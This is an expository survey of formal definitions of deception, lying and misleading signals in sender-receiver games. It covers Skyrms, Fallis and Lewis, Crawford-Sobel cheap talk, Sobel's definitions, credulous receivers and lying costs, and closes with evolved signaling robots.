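In this counterexample, dry land is only tied for best at $x = 1$, where it and the water are each worth 5 to the male. If amphibious females were slightly more common than terrestrial ones, the water would become better before $x$ reached 1, and the imitation would be non-maintaining after all. If they were slightly less common, dry land would stay strictly best and the counterexample would stand without a tie. So the objection survives, and this sensitivity to relative numbers arguably strengthens it. When only one amphibious female in ten sends A, it is odd that whether she is deceiving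 should depend on a slight difference in numbers that affects the males' behavior only once nearly all amphibious females send A.

Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, makes a similar objection to the proposal, using games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. An alarm example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. A predator is present on 2 percent of days. Fleeing reduces the receiver's payoff by 1, and staying when a predator is present reduces it by 100, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 percent. The sender always calls when there is a predator, and also calls on 90 percent of safe days to get the food that others leave behind. About 98 percent of alarms are false, yet the receiver should still flee at every alarm, because the chance of a predator is then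 2.2 percent. It should stay when it hears nothing, because the sender is silent only on safe days.

This receiver keeps acting on a signal that it has almost no reason to believe. Each false alarm also misleads it very little, lowering the probability it assigns to safety from 98 to 97.8 percent. "Undermining trust" can mean that receivers stop responding to a signal or that they stop believing it, and frequent deception may cause one without the other.

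Fallis and Lewis agree with Martínez that deception need not undermine a signal, but they question his examples and the wording of his test for non-maintaining uses. He counts a use as non-maintaining only if making it universal would lead the receiver to treat all signals alike. They reply that in one of his games the sender would then send only that signal. The receiver would always act the same way, but only because no other signal came, and would still respond differently to another one. They also think his example of deception without non-maintaining uses contains such a use by their own test, because the receiver eventually stops giving its original response to the signal.

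Fallis and Lewis also argue that a non-maintaining use of a signal need not be deceptive. In the 7/9 equilibrium of Skyrms's game, amphibious females send B with probability 7/9 and terrestrial females with probability 2/9, and males respond by choosing the beach. An amphibious female who sends B makes the male's probabilities more accurate. But if amphibious females sent B with probability above 8/9, he would do better to choose the water, so this informative use is non-maintaining. Fallis and Lewis say he has then stopped listening, since he would also choose the water without any signal. That description is doubtful, because he switches when B has become better evidence that the female is amphibious. A defender of Godfrey-Smith could require that the receiver switch because the signal has become less informative. This would resolve the case of B, but not the imitation in the two-signal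 game.

### Departing from the common usage

Receivers often can't tell one sender from another and can only respond to what senders do on average. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, therefore brings the population of senders into the definition. A sender $G$ misuses signal $m$ in state $s$ if

$$P(s \mid m \text{ from } G) > P(s \mid m \text{ from the population})$$

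$$P(s' \mid m \text{ from } G) < P(s' \mid m \text{ from the population}) \ \text{ for some } s' \neq s$$

A receiver who knows only the signal's average usage will then assign too little probability to the true state and too much to a false one. On this account, deception is misuse that benefits the sender.

For example, suppose that half of all used cars are defective. The average seller describes every sound car as sound, but also describes one in ten defective cars that way. A buyer who hears "sound" should put the chance of a defect at 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. One rogue seller describes every car as sound, so the chance that a car she describes this way is defective is 50 percent. Each time she sells a defective car as sound, she misuses the word, and she profits because the buyer judges her by what other sellers do.

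Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population can deceive in the same way. If every female in the 7/9 equilibrium follows the same mixed strategy, none of them departs from the average, yet Fallis and Lewis think an amphibious female who sends A deceives the male.

Misuse also depends on whether all females imitate some of the time or some lineages always imitate, even if the male sees the same mixture of signals. Suppose that $x$ is 2/7 in the two-signal game. If every female sends A two times in seven when amphibious, there is no misuse. If instead two lineages in seven always send A when amphibious and the others never do, the imitating lineages misuse it. Their members send A whether they are terrestrial or amphibious, so an A from one of them gives a probability of 1/2 that she is amphibious, compared with 2/9 for an A from the population as a whole. With separate lineages, the misuse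 ends only when $x$ reaches 1, after the misleading effect has ended by either scoring rule. It would still not be deception by McWhirter's full definition, because he keeps Skyrms's measure of the sender's benefit, and the imitator gets 5 when full disclosure would bring her 10.

Misuse also doesn't have to mislead. In another example from Fallis and Lewis, a signal from the population moves the probabilities of three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A rogue differs from the population only in being more precise. She sends the signal in the first two states but never in the third, so from her it would justify (1/2, 1/2, 0). Sending it in the first state is misuse, even though it improves the receiver's probabilities.

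McWhirter, in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, applies his definition to begging chicks and to bluffing by stomatopods (mantis shrimps). He also argues, against Kant, that the definition allows universal deception in equilibrium. Misuse, at least, can be universal. If half the senders use A for rain and B for dry weather, and the other half do the reverse, then every signal departs from the average usage. But the average usage is uninformative, so no sender misleads a receiver who knows it. Universal deception in this sense can occur without anyone forming a false impression, which makes it quite different from what Kant denied.

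### What keeps a signal in use

In the alarm example, nearly every alarm comes on a safe day, but the rare predators are the reason to respond to alarms. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, by Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, bases a notion of meaning on this kind of fact. It distinguishes a signal's informational content, which concerns the probabilities of states, from its functional content, which concerns how much different states help to stabilize senders' and receivers' use of the signal at equilibrium.

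If this idea is applied in a natural way, the alarm is about predators, because the receiver gains from fleeing only when a predator is present. This holds even though the alarm raises the probability of a predator only from 2 to 2.2 percent. A false alarm therefore has false content, no matter how common false alarms are. By the same reasoning, a predatory firefly's flash is false at equilibrium. Skyrms and Barrett reach that result from the flash's use in real courtship, whereas functional content comes from what stabilizes the signal in the game itself.

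Shea and colleagues treat the vague signal in Skyrms's game as strategic withholding of information rather than deception. In their own example of deception, the signal lowers the probability of the true state from 3/4 to 1/2, and sending it is part of an equilibrium strategy. Fallis and Lewis point out that they would also count this as deception.

The accounts disagree about the two-signal game at $x = 1$. A male who takes an A sender to dry land gains only if she is terrestrial, so the functional content of A is plausibly still "terrestrial", and an amphibious female who sends it still sends something false. Whether the deception was temporary therefore depends on whether deception requires less accurate probabilities or only false content. Fallis and Lewis have since moved toward content themselves. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they revise their earlier verdict on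 the firefly and give an account of signal meaning under which mimicry does mislead its victims.

Functional content is difficult to assign because it requires identifying what a signal's use has been selected for. Christie, Brusse and colleagues have criticized this way of assigning functions. Shea considers whether his theory works when selection is frequency-dependent, meaning that a behavior's success depends on how common it is, as is the case for many deceptive signals. In his theory, functions can come from learning from feedback as well as from natural selection, so in principle it could apply to a trained program.

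### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

The definitions so far concern the use of a single signal. In *Deception as cooperation* (2019), Martínez argues that this is the wrong unit for judging whether one player manipulates the other. He treats the sender as an encoder and the receiver as a decoder, who together build a code from states to acts. Code designers often accept some error, called distortion, in order to transmit less information. Rate-distortion theory gives the lowest rate of information that keeps the average distortion within a chosen limit.

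In a signaling game, the payoffs supply the measure of distortion:

$$d(s, a) = \frac{\pi_{\max} - \pi(s, a)}{\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\min}}$$

Distortion is 0 for the best payoff in the table and 1 for the worst. The rate is the mutual information between states and acts, which is the average number of bits the act reveals about the state. In Lewis's game with three equally likely states, players who don't communicate have a distortion of at least 2/3, and eliminating distortion takes 1.58 bits. When interests differ, sender and receiver each have their own distortion, and rate-distortion theory gives the achievable pairs and the rate each pair requires before anyone has chosen a strategy.

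In Skyrms's game, the best achievable pairs lie on a straight line between the sender's favorite arrangement and the receiver's. Along this line, neither player can gain without a loss to the other. Distortions there convert directly into average payoffs:

| Arrangement | Female | Male | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for sender | 10 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Equal distortion | 8.93 | 8.93 | No |
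| Center of the line | 7.33 | 9.33 | No |
| Best for receiver | 4.67 | 10 | Yes |

Without communication, she would average 4 and he would average 6.67. Both therefore gain from every arrangement in the table, including the "best for sender" one that Skyrms describes as manipulation.

Martínez then gives a code for the center of the line. Terrestrial females send a "dry land" signal with probability 0.3 and a "beach" signal otherwise. Amphibious females send a "water" signal with probability 0.7 and "beach" otherwise, while aquatic females always send "water". After "beach", the male's probabilities that the female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.3, she gets 10 and he gets 8. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and the signal also misleads by the logarithmic and Brier rules.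 But Martínez finds it awkward to speak of manipulation when the code as a whole balances both players' interests.

Martínez adds that receivers have power too. In the "best for receiver" equilibrium, terrestrial females send one signal and the others send a second. The male goes to dry land on the first and to the water on the second. He never goes to the beach, so terrestrial and amphibious females get a payoff of only 2. If the females manipulate the male in their favorite equilibrium, he must be manipulating them in this one. Martínez disputes the claim that whoever deceives in this sense is exploiting someone, but he doesn't reject Skyrms's definition of deception.

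The weakness of the fairer arrangements is that, as Martínez concedes, they are not equilibria. A terrestrial female gets 2 from her honest signal but could get 10 by always sending "beach", so selection would soon destroy the balance. The center shows what two cooperative designers might agree on, which differs considerably from what players with these payoffs will learn to do.

A code can also be fair without using signals that reduce accuracy. Zack Davis, in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, describes compromises in which the sender sometimes distinguishes terrestrial from amphibious and sometimes uses one signal for both. If she distinguishes them half the time, and aquatic females have their own signal, the players average the same 7.33 and 9.33 as at the center. The shared signal now gives the states probabilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0), which rules out a false state and so isn't misleading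 by Fallis and Lewis's standard. This code requires a slightly higher rate, about 0.79 bits instead of 0.74. Martínez's argument is therefore stronger against Skyrms, for whom the shared signal is still deceptive, than against a definition based on accuracy.

Davis accepts much of the argument but draws a less comfortable conclusion. He imagines a public health agency that advises people against buying masks during a shortage, to save them for doctors. If the agency's messages only link states of the world to acts, it has chosen an efficient code and done nothing objectionable. It is dishonest only if its messages are claims about the world, and Davis regards such claims as a fragile achievement that simple signaling games don't contain.

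One reader replies to Davis that the agency loses credibility and so has less influence the next time it speaks. That loss is real, but it doesn't appear in a payoff table for a single message. Another reader suggests that deception departs from the way most senders use a code, much as McWhirter proposed. Since listeners can't easily identify the deceivers, they must tolerate being misled, trust everyone less, or work to tell senders apart.

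Davis would still distinguish messages that help others see what matters for their decisions from messages designed to control those decisions. In a game, an experimenter can look for this difference by changing the sender's payoffs. Suppose that in Skyrms's game, the payoff to terrestrial and amphibious females from the acts that males prefer rose from 2 to 12. A female who had used the vague signal to get males to the beach would now want to reveal her type. If she had used it because she had too few signals, she would keep using it until she had more.

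## The biased adviser of Crawford and Sobel, and the difference between lying and deceiving

Changing the sender's payoffs is easiest in a game where a single number measures the conflict of interest. Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced such a game in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and economists now call it the Crawford-Sobel game. The sender is an expert whose advice is cheap talk, and the receiver knows the expert is biased.

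Suppose a financial adviser knows what share $s$ of his savings a client should put into a fund. Every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She sends him a message, and he then chooses a share $a$. The payoffs are

$$U_R = -(a-s)^2 \qquad\qquad U_S = -(a-s-b)^2$$

The client does best if he invests exactly $s$, while the adviser wants him to invest $s+b$. Both know the bias $b$.

Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the client believed every number, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 who knew that the right share was 0.30 would say 0.42. If the client subtracted 0.12 from every number, she would say 0.54.

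### Why the adviser reveals only an interval

Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the actual state. If all states are equally likely, the receiver chooses the middle of that interval.

Consider an adviser who observes a state $t_i$ exactly on the boundary between two intervals. She must be indifferent between the two messages. If she strictly preferred the upper one, so would an adviser who had observed a slightly lower state, and the boundary would move. Her ideal act $t_i + b$ therefore lies halfway between the acts that the two messages produce:

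$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. The upper message has to be this vague so that it leads to an act too high even for an adviser on the boundary, who would otherwise always exaggerate.

With $N$ intervals, the lengths must add up to 1, so the lowest interval has length $(1 - 2bN(N-1))/N$. This has to be positive, which limits $N$. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who use the game to test language models, as others have done with learning programs, give the largest possible number as

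$$N_{\max} = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. There is also an equilibrium with every smaller number of intervals, down to a single one, which is babbling. Two intervals require $4b < 1$, so only babbling remains once the bias reaches 1/4.

With a bias of 0.12, the formula gives two intervals. The lower one has length $(1 - 0.48)/2 = 0.26$, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1], and the client invests 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who observes 0.26 wants him to invest 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both acts. We call the two messages "low" and "high".

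The following table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The losses are averages over all states:

| Bias | Boundaries between intervals | Client's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.08 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.083 | 0.146 |

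The adviser gains nothing from her freedom to exaggerate. The client invests 0.5 on average in every equilibrium, so the adviser can't raise his average investment, and vague messages only make it less precise. With a bias of 0.12, she would lose just 0.014 on average if she could commit to revealing the state. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that the ability to lie therefore harms both players.

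### An informative message that worsens the estimate

Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the state is 0.30. The adviser would like the client to invest 0.42. She sends "high" because 0.63 is closer to 0.42 than 0.13 is. Her message moves the client's best estimate from 0.50 to 0.63, which is further from the truth.

Yet "high" only rules out states below 0.26, none of which is the true state. The client's probability density at the true state rises from 1 to 1/0.74, or about 1.35. His probabilities have therefore become more accurate by the logarithmic rule, which Fallis and Lewis use to judge whether a signal misleads. They have also become more accurate by the version of the Brier rule for continuous quantities.

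Neither rule depends on how far a false state is from the true one. This didn't matter in the mating games, where the three types of female have no natural order, but it matters here because the client's loss depends on distance. Forecasters of quantities such as temperature often use the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a forecast's cumulative probabilities with those of a perfect forecast. The score penalizes probability more heavily the further it lies from the truth. Lower scores are better, and the message raises the client's score from 0.12 to 0.21.

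The shell game that Fallis and Lewis use against Skyrms is therefore less persuasive here. Seeing that one cup is empty doesn't move anyone's guess away from the ball, but ruling out the bottom quarter of a scale can move an estimate away from the truth. Fallis and Lewis could reply that the client has still learned something true and merely has an unlucky estimate. An experimenter would be safer choosing a measure of accuracy that fits the receiver's payoffs.

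The message doesn't bias the client's investment on average. When he hears "high", he invests a share of 0.63, which is the average of the right shares, so he invests too much in some states and too little in others.

### Sobel's definitions

Sobel defines lying, deception and damage separately, so that a message can have any of these properties without the others. He follows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker says, how the audience interprets it, and what happens as a result.

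Whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and the actual state, not on the speaker's intentions or the effect on the audience. Suppose that for every set of states $A$, there is a message with the accepted meaning "the state is in $A$". The message is true if the actual state is in $A$ and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if $A$ contains only the actual state. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie.

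Deception concerns the receiver's beliefs. In state $s$, message $m$ is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message $n$, with $P(s \mid n) > 0$, such that

$$P(\cdot \mid m) = p\,P(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho \qquad \text{with } 0 \le p < 1 \text{ and } \rho(s) = 0$$

The beliefs after $m$ are a mixture of the beliefs after $n$ and some beliefs $\rho$ that give the true state zero probability. Replacing $n$ with $m$ therefore makes the true state less likely relative to some other states, without making it more likely relative to any.

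Sobel calls $m$ strongly deceptive if some other message $n$ produces different beliefs that satisfy

$$P(\cdot \mid n) = p\,P(\cdot \mid m) + (1-p)\,I_s \qquad \text{with } 0 \le p < 1$$

where $I_s$ is certainty that the state is $s$. The beliefs after $n$ then lie on the straight path from the beliefs after $m$ to the truth. With two states, the two definitions coincide. With more, strong deception is rare, since three sets of probabilities seldom lie on one line.

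Damage concerns the receiver's payoff. Message $m$ is damaging in state $s$ if the sender could have sent a message $n$ that would have led the receiver to a better act:

$$U_R(s, a(m)) < U_R(s, a(n))$$

Sobel's definitions of deception and damage both compare a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, whereas Skyrms, like Fallis and Lewis, compares the receiver's beliefs with the prior. Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline because a message could count as deceptive even if the receiver ignored it, and because a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving a receiver who is not playing an equilibrium. Under his definition, a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deception, and nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages.

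At state 0.30, the message "high" is true but incomplete if its accepted meaning is "the right share is between 0.26 and 1". Whether the adviser lies depends entirely on the wording. If the players used "between 0 and 0.26" for the upper interval and "between 0.26 and 1" for the lower one, the adviser would lie in every state, yet the client would learn and do the same things. Sobel proves that the sender can use either true or false words in any informative equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel game.

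The message "high" isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition, because the only alternative is "low", after which the client would consider the true state of 0.30 impossible. But it is damaging, because it leads the client to miss the right share by 0.33, while "low" would have led him to miss it by only 0.17. The same is true of all states between 0.26 and 0.38. A zone like this, of width $b$, lies above every boundary.

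The client knows this can happen, but he could prevent it only by ignoring the adviser, which would be worse for him on average. Sobel describes the receiver as deceived in these states, though not on average. But his formal definition doesn't count such cases as deception.

The definitions disagree about most states in which the adviser sends "high":

| Criterion | States between 0.26 and 1 that meet it |
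|---|---|
| The client's estimate moves away from the truth | 0.26 to 0.565 |
| The density at the true state falls | None |
| Skyrms's deception | 0.39 to 0.63 |
| Sobel's deception | None |
| Sobel's damage | 0.26 to 0.38 |

Skyrms's definition excludes the state 0.30 because the adviser would have been better off if the client had known the truth. The client would then have invested 0.30, which is 0.12 below her ideal, whereas 0.63 is 0.21 above it. No state meets both Skyrms's conditions for deception and Sobel's condition for damage. An experimenter who reported only that the adviser "harmed the client by misleading him" would leave it unclear when this had happened.

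Sobel shows that deception and damage go together if the receiver gets nothing unless he chooses exactly the right act. In the Crawford-Sobel game, a near miss is better for the receiver than a wide one, so one can occur without the other. Sobel suggests that where states have a natural order, a definition could count beliefs concentrated near the true state as closer to the truth. Under a definition that used the ranked score, "high" would be deceptive at 0.30, because the beliefs that "low" produces, though false, are closer to 0.30 overall than those "high" produces.

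Under Sobel's definition, whether an equilibrium involves deception can also depend on a message that nobody sends. Suppose the client would interpret some unused message as "the right share is below 0.2" and invest 0.1. The adviser never wants to send it, because she prefers 0.13 to 0.1 in every state. But it would give the client more accurate beliefs whenever the state is below 0.2, so sending "low" in those states is deceptive. If the client would instead treat the unused message like "low", there is no deception, although both players behave as before. To apply this definition to artificial players, an experimenter would have to test how the receiver responds to messages that the sender never uses.

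### Lies without deception, and deception in equilibrium

Suppose the adviser says "the right share is 0.5" whatever she observes, and the client ignores her. She lies in every state but one, yet she deceives nobody. A lie can also be informative if the audience expects it. If everyone knows how much recommenders exaggerate, a reader can work out the truth from an inflated letter.

Conversely, a sender can deceive without lying. Economists study disclosure games in which the penalty for a false statement is high enough to rule out lying, but the sender may withhold information. By Sobel's definition, a sender who reveals only part of the truth in such a game deceives the receiver if she could have revealed all of it. Fallis and Lewis would say that she keeps the receiver ignorant but doesn't deceive him. Sobel's definition is broader in this respect because it compares what the receiver believes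 with what he could have learned.

Deception can also persist in equilibrium, even though the receiver knows how often the sender lies. Sobel illustrates this with an auditing model by the economist Kristóf Madarász; the numbers used here are invented. Half of all projects are sound, and a manager knows whether hers is. She gets a bonus of 1 for reporting that it is sound, but pays a fine of 5 if an audit reveals that it isn't. The owner estimates the project's value, which is 1 if it is sound and 0 if not, and loses the square of his error. He can audit a report at a cost that only he knows, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8.

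In equilibrium, the manager reports every sound project truthfully but also reports one in four unsound projects as sound. After a favorable report, the probability that the project is sound is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. If the owner doesn't audit, he estimates the project's value at 0.8 and expects a loss of 0.16. He audits when an audit costs less than 0.16, which happens one time in five. The expected fine for a false report is then 1, which equals the bonus, so the manager is willing to lie some of the time.

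Her false reports are lies, and they are deceptive because an honest report would have made the owner certain of the truth. They are also damaging because they lead him either to pay for an audit or to make a large error. Since there are only two states, the definitions based on accuracy all classify the reports as misleading, as the owner's probability for the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.2. His probabilities are still perfectly calibrated, and he could not improve on his strategy.

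Sobel's definition doesn't require the sender to benefit from deceiving. He uses a separate term, "bluff", for a deceptive message that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had already known the state. The manager's false reports are bluffs because she would gain nothing from lying to an owner who knew the project was unsound.

### Credulous receivers

In all these equilibria, the receiver is sometimes wrong but not systematically wrong. Systematic error requires some receivers to interpret messages differently from how senders use them.

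The simplest such receiver is credulous, which Sobel defines as taking the accepted meaning of every message as true. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an audience in which a share $q$ is credulous and the rest reason strategically. In one application, an analyst publishes a forecast to a market of investors and cares only about their average response. Real analysts tend to give overoptimistic recommendations about companies their firms do business with. Cheap talk alone has trouble explaining this, because the words in a cheap-talk equilibrium are arbitrary.

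Suppose the payoffs are quadratic as before, but the state, perhaps the value of a stock, has no upper limit. Strategic investors work out the true state $s$, while credulous ones act on the published forecast $m$. The analyst wants the average response to be $s + b$, so

$$(1-q)\,s + q\,m = s + b \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad m = s + \frac{b}{q}$$

If the bias is 0.12 and one investor in five is credulous, the adviser adds 0.6 to every forecast. A stock worth 0.30 gets a forecast of 0.90. Strategic investors subtract 0.6 and act on 0.30, while credulous investors act on 0.90, so the average action is 0.42, which is what she wants. She lies to both groups but deceives only the credulous investors.

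The analyst tells larger lies when fewer investors are credulous, adding 2.4 if only one in twenty is. Each credulous investor then loses $(b/q)^2$, and since they make up a share $q$ of the market, the average loss per investor is $b^2/q$. This average rises from 0.072 to 0.288 as the credulous share falls from a fifth to a twentieth. Educating some credulous investors would therefore protect them but increase the losses of those who remain credulous.

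This result depends on an unlimited range of states and on a sender who cares only about the average response. If there is just one receiver, who may or may not be credulous, the analyst can't offset one response against another. Kartik and colleagues show that the analyst still reveals the state to a strategic receiver through an inflated forecast. She doesn't inflate it further because a credulous receiver would already do more than even she wants. This happens even if the receiver isn't credulous, as long as she thinks he might be.

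Credulity also changes who benefits from honesty. In the Crawford-Sobel game, the adviser's bias only makes the advice less precise, so an investment bank would want to separate its analysts from its deal makers without being told to. If some clients are credulous, the bank can systematically mislead them and may prefer to keep analysts and deal makers together. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for regulators to require the separation.

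They define deception more narrowly than Sobel does, as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them. They consider this incompatible with standard equilibrium, in which beliefs can be imprecise but not incorrect. By this standard, the manager in the auditing example deceives nobody, because the owner correctly believes that one favorable report in five is false. The definition seems too narrow for testing whether a particular false message misled a particular receiver, but it fits the question of whether receivers have misjudged the sender's policy.

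### Lying costs and inflated language

Senders may exaggerate even when every receiver is strategic. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modifies the Crawford-Sobel game so that misreporting directly lowers the sender's payoff. This loss could represent penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. It is smallest when the sender tells the truth and grows at an increasing rate as the report moves further from the truth.

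With quadratic payoffs, let the cost of claiming $m$ in state $s$ be $k(m-s)^2$. Suppose the client can work out the state from the claim. If the adviser pretends that the state is slightly higher than it is, she gains at a rate of $2b$. The additional cost of the larger claim grows at a rate of $2k(m-s)\,m'(s)$, where $m'(s)$ is how fast claims rise with the state. In equilibrium these are equal, so

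$$m'(s) = \frac{b}{k\,(m(s) - s)} \qquad \text{with } m(0) = 0$$

The equation has a solution in which the sender's claim rises with the true state only if the claim exceeds that state. Kartik calls this inflated language, meaning that the sender claims a higher state than she would if the receiver already knew the truth.

With a bias of 0.12 and $k = 1$, the exaggeration starts at zero and soon approaches 0.12. At state 0.30 the adviser claims about 0.416. This is a lie, but it informs the client perfectly, because he knows how much she exaggerates and invests 0.30. If she honestly said 0.30, he would think the right share was only 0.19, because that is the state in which she normally says 0.30. Telling the truth would therefore be deceptive by Sobel's definition.

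This can't continue to the top of the scale, because no claim can exceed 1. When the state is above about 0.83, the adviser always claims 1, and the client invests about 0.92. Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind, in which different states lead to the same claim, remains however high the cost of lying. If the state has no upper limit, as in the credulity model, claims can rise indefinitely and every state can be revealed.

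With the lying cost, the client's average loss falls from 0.035 to 0.0004, and the adviser's falls from 0.050 to about 0.027, even including the lying cost of her exaggerations. If $k$ is very small, however, the adviser reveals only which interval contains the state, as in the original game, and the literal meaning of every message she sends is that the state is the highest possible. If $k$ is very large, her claims are close to the truth.

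Lying costs thus produce systematically false statements but not systematically false beliefs. An experimenter who only counted false statements would find one in nearly every state, although the receiver learns the exact truth in more than four-fifths of all states. Beliefs are systematically wrong only if some receivers take the claims literally. A sender who might face such a credulous receiver acts as if lying were costly. Kartik shows that if the receiver is credulous with probability $q$, the effect is the same as that of a lying cost with $k = q/(1-q)$, except that the least costly claim is the one that leads a credulous receiver to the sender's favorite act, not the truth.

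### Separate costs for lying and for deceiving

Someone who wants honest communication could penalize false statements or false impressions. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares the effects of the two penalties in a single model. The difference matters in this model because language is imperfect, so a literally correct statement can mislead. For example, a job applicant may accurately report credentials that poorly reflect her ability.

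Let $s$ be the applicant's ability and $s + x$ what her credentials literally support, where $x$ is random language noise that only she observes. She submits a report $r$, and the employer forms an estimate $\hat{s}(r)$. In the version where she knows her ability exactly, her payoff is

$$\hat{s}(r) - \frac{c}{2}\,(r - s - x)^2 - \frac{e}{2}\,\big(\hat{s}(r) - s\big)^2$$

She always wants a higher estimate. The parameter $c$ sets the penalty for lying, which depends on how far her report is from the literally correct one. The parameter $e$ sets the penalty for deceiving, which depends on how far the employer's estimate is from what she knows.

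Bertomeu and Cheynel build on Sobel's distinction, but their measure of deception is much broader than his definition. They count any gap between the employer's estimate and the truth as deception, whether or not a better message was available. In the Crawford-Sobel game, even an adviser who babbled would be deceiving by this measure whenever the state wasn't 0.5. Sobel considers calling every message that leaves the receiver with inaccurate beliefs deceptive, but he rejects this because it would count too much as deception.

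They look for equilibria in which the report and the estimate are linear. If ability and language noise are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their formulas give the following results:

| Lying cost $c$ | Deception cost $e$ | Weight of language noise in report | Uncertainty left (1 without a report) | Average exaggeration | Sender's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
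| 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 9.10 | 4.18 |

Raising the lying cost reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because the applicant stays closer to her credentials, including the part that doesn't reflect her ability. Raising the deception cost leads her to correct for the flaws in her credentials, so the employer learns more. She also exaggerates more, because he gives more weight to a more informative report. The additional exaggeration doesn't mislead him, since it is the same in every state and he can subtract it.

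In the last row, the lying cost approaches zero while the deception cost stays the same. Reports become almost perfectly informative, but the exaggeration and its cost grow without bound. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking this limit literally, and they expect a sender would refuse to communicate if it could. If the lying cost is exactly zero, the only linear equilibrium is babbling, and informative communication is possible only through intervals, as in the Crawford-Sobel game.

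They conclude that a very high deception cost with some tolerance for lying gets nearly full information from the sender at the lowest cost. In the example above, the best lying cost is 1, and the sender's average cost approaches 1 as the deception cost rises. This policy would be difficult to apply outside a game, because penalizing deception requires knowing what the sender knew and what the receiver came to believe, while penalizing lying requires only the message, the facts and an agreed standard of literal truth.

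An additional penalty for messages that are both false and misleading could improve the outcome further. This penalty is a constant times the product of the two gaps, $(r - s - x)$ and $(\hat{s}(r) - s)$. With a suitable constant and a very high deception cost, the employer learns almost everything and the sender's average cost approaches zero. However, the product is negative when an applicant overstates her credentials and the employer still underestimates her, so this part of the scheme would reward her for the false report. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore propose it as a way to represent the idea that lies that mislead nobody deserve milder treatment, not as a literal system of fines. They also leave open whether equilibria outside the linear class would allow more efficient communication.

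## Robots and learning programs that acquire signals from scratch

Equilibrium analysis describes players who have already adjusted to each other. It doesn't show whether a machine that starts with random behavior would reach an equilibrium, or what its signals would be like on the way. Researchers have studied these questions with robots that evolve and programs that learn from payoffs, using signals that initially mean nothing.

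### Food, poison and blue lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed groups of ten robots in a three-by-three-meter arena. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light visible throughout the arena, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was gray for food and black for poison. In a one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second on the food disc and lost one for every twentieth of a second on the poison disc.

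Each robot also had a ring that could glow blue and a camera that could detect blue light, so every robot was both a sender and a receiver. Producing the light carried no penalty. But at most eight of the ten robots could feed at the same time, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its own place.

A small neural network controlled each robot, and a 240-bit genome encoded the strengths of its 30 connections. The genomes were random at first. After ten trials, the experimenters selected the parents of the next generation and recombined and mutated their genomes. They repeated this in a physics simulator for 500 generations, with populations of 1,000 robots. Real robots with the evolved controllers later behaved the same way.

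The experimenters varied the conflict of interest without changing the points. A colony consisted either of ten clones or of ten unrelated robots. The parents were either the 200 robots with the highest individual scores or all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. When a clone loses its place at the food to another clone, the winner has the same genome. Under colony selection, another member's equal gain offsets a robot's loss. Only unrelated robots selected as individuals compete fully with the rest of their colony.

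The experimenters ran each of the four combinations with 20 separate populations and compared the results with those of populations whose blue lights didn't work. In three combinations, working lights raised average performance by 7 to 17 percent. In the fourth, where the robots were unrelated and selected individually, working lights lowered it by 4.7 percent.

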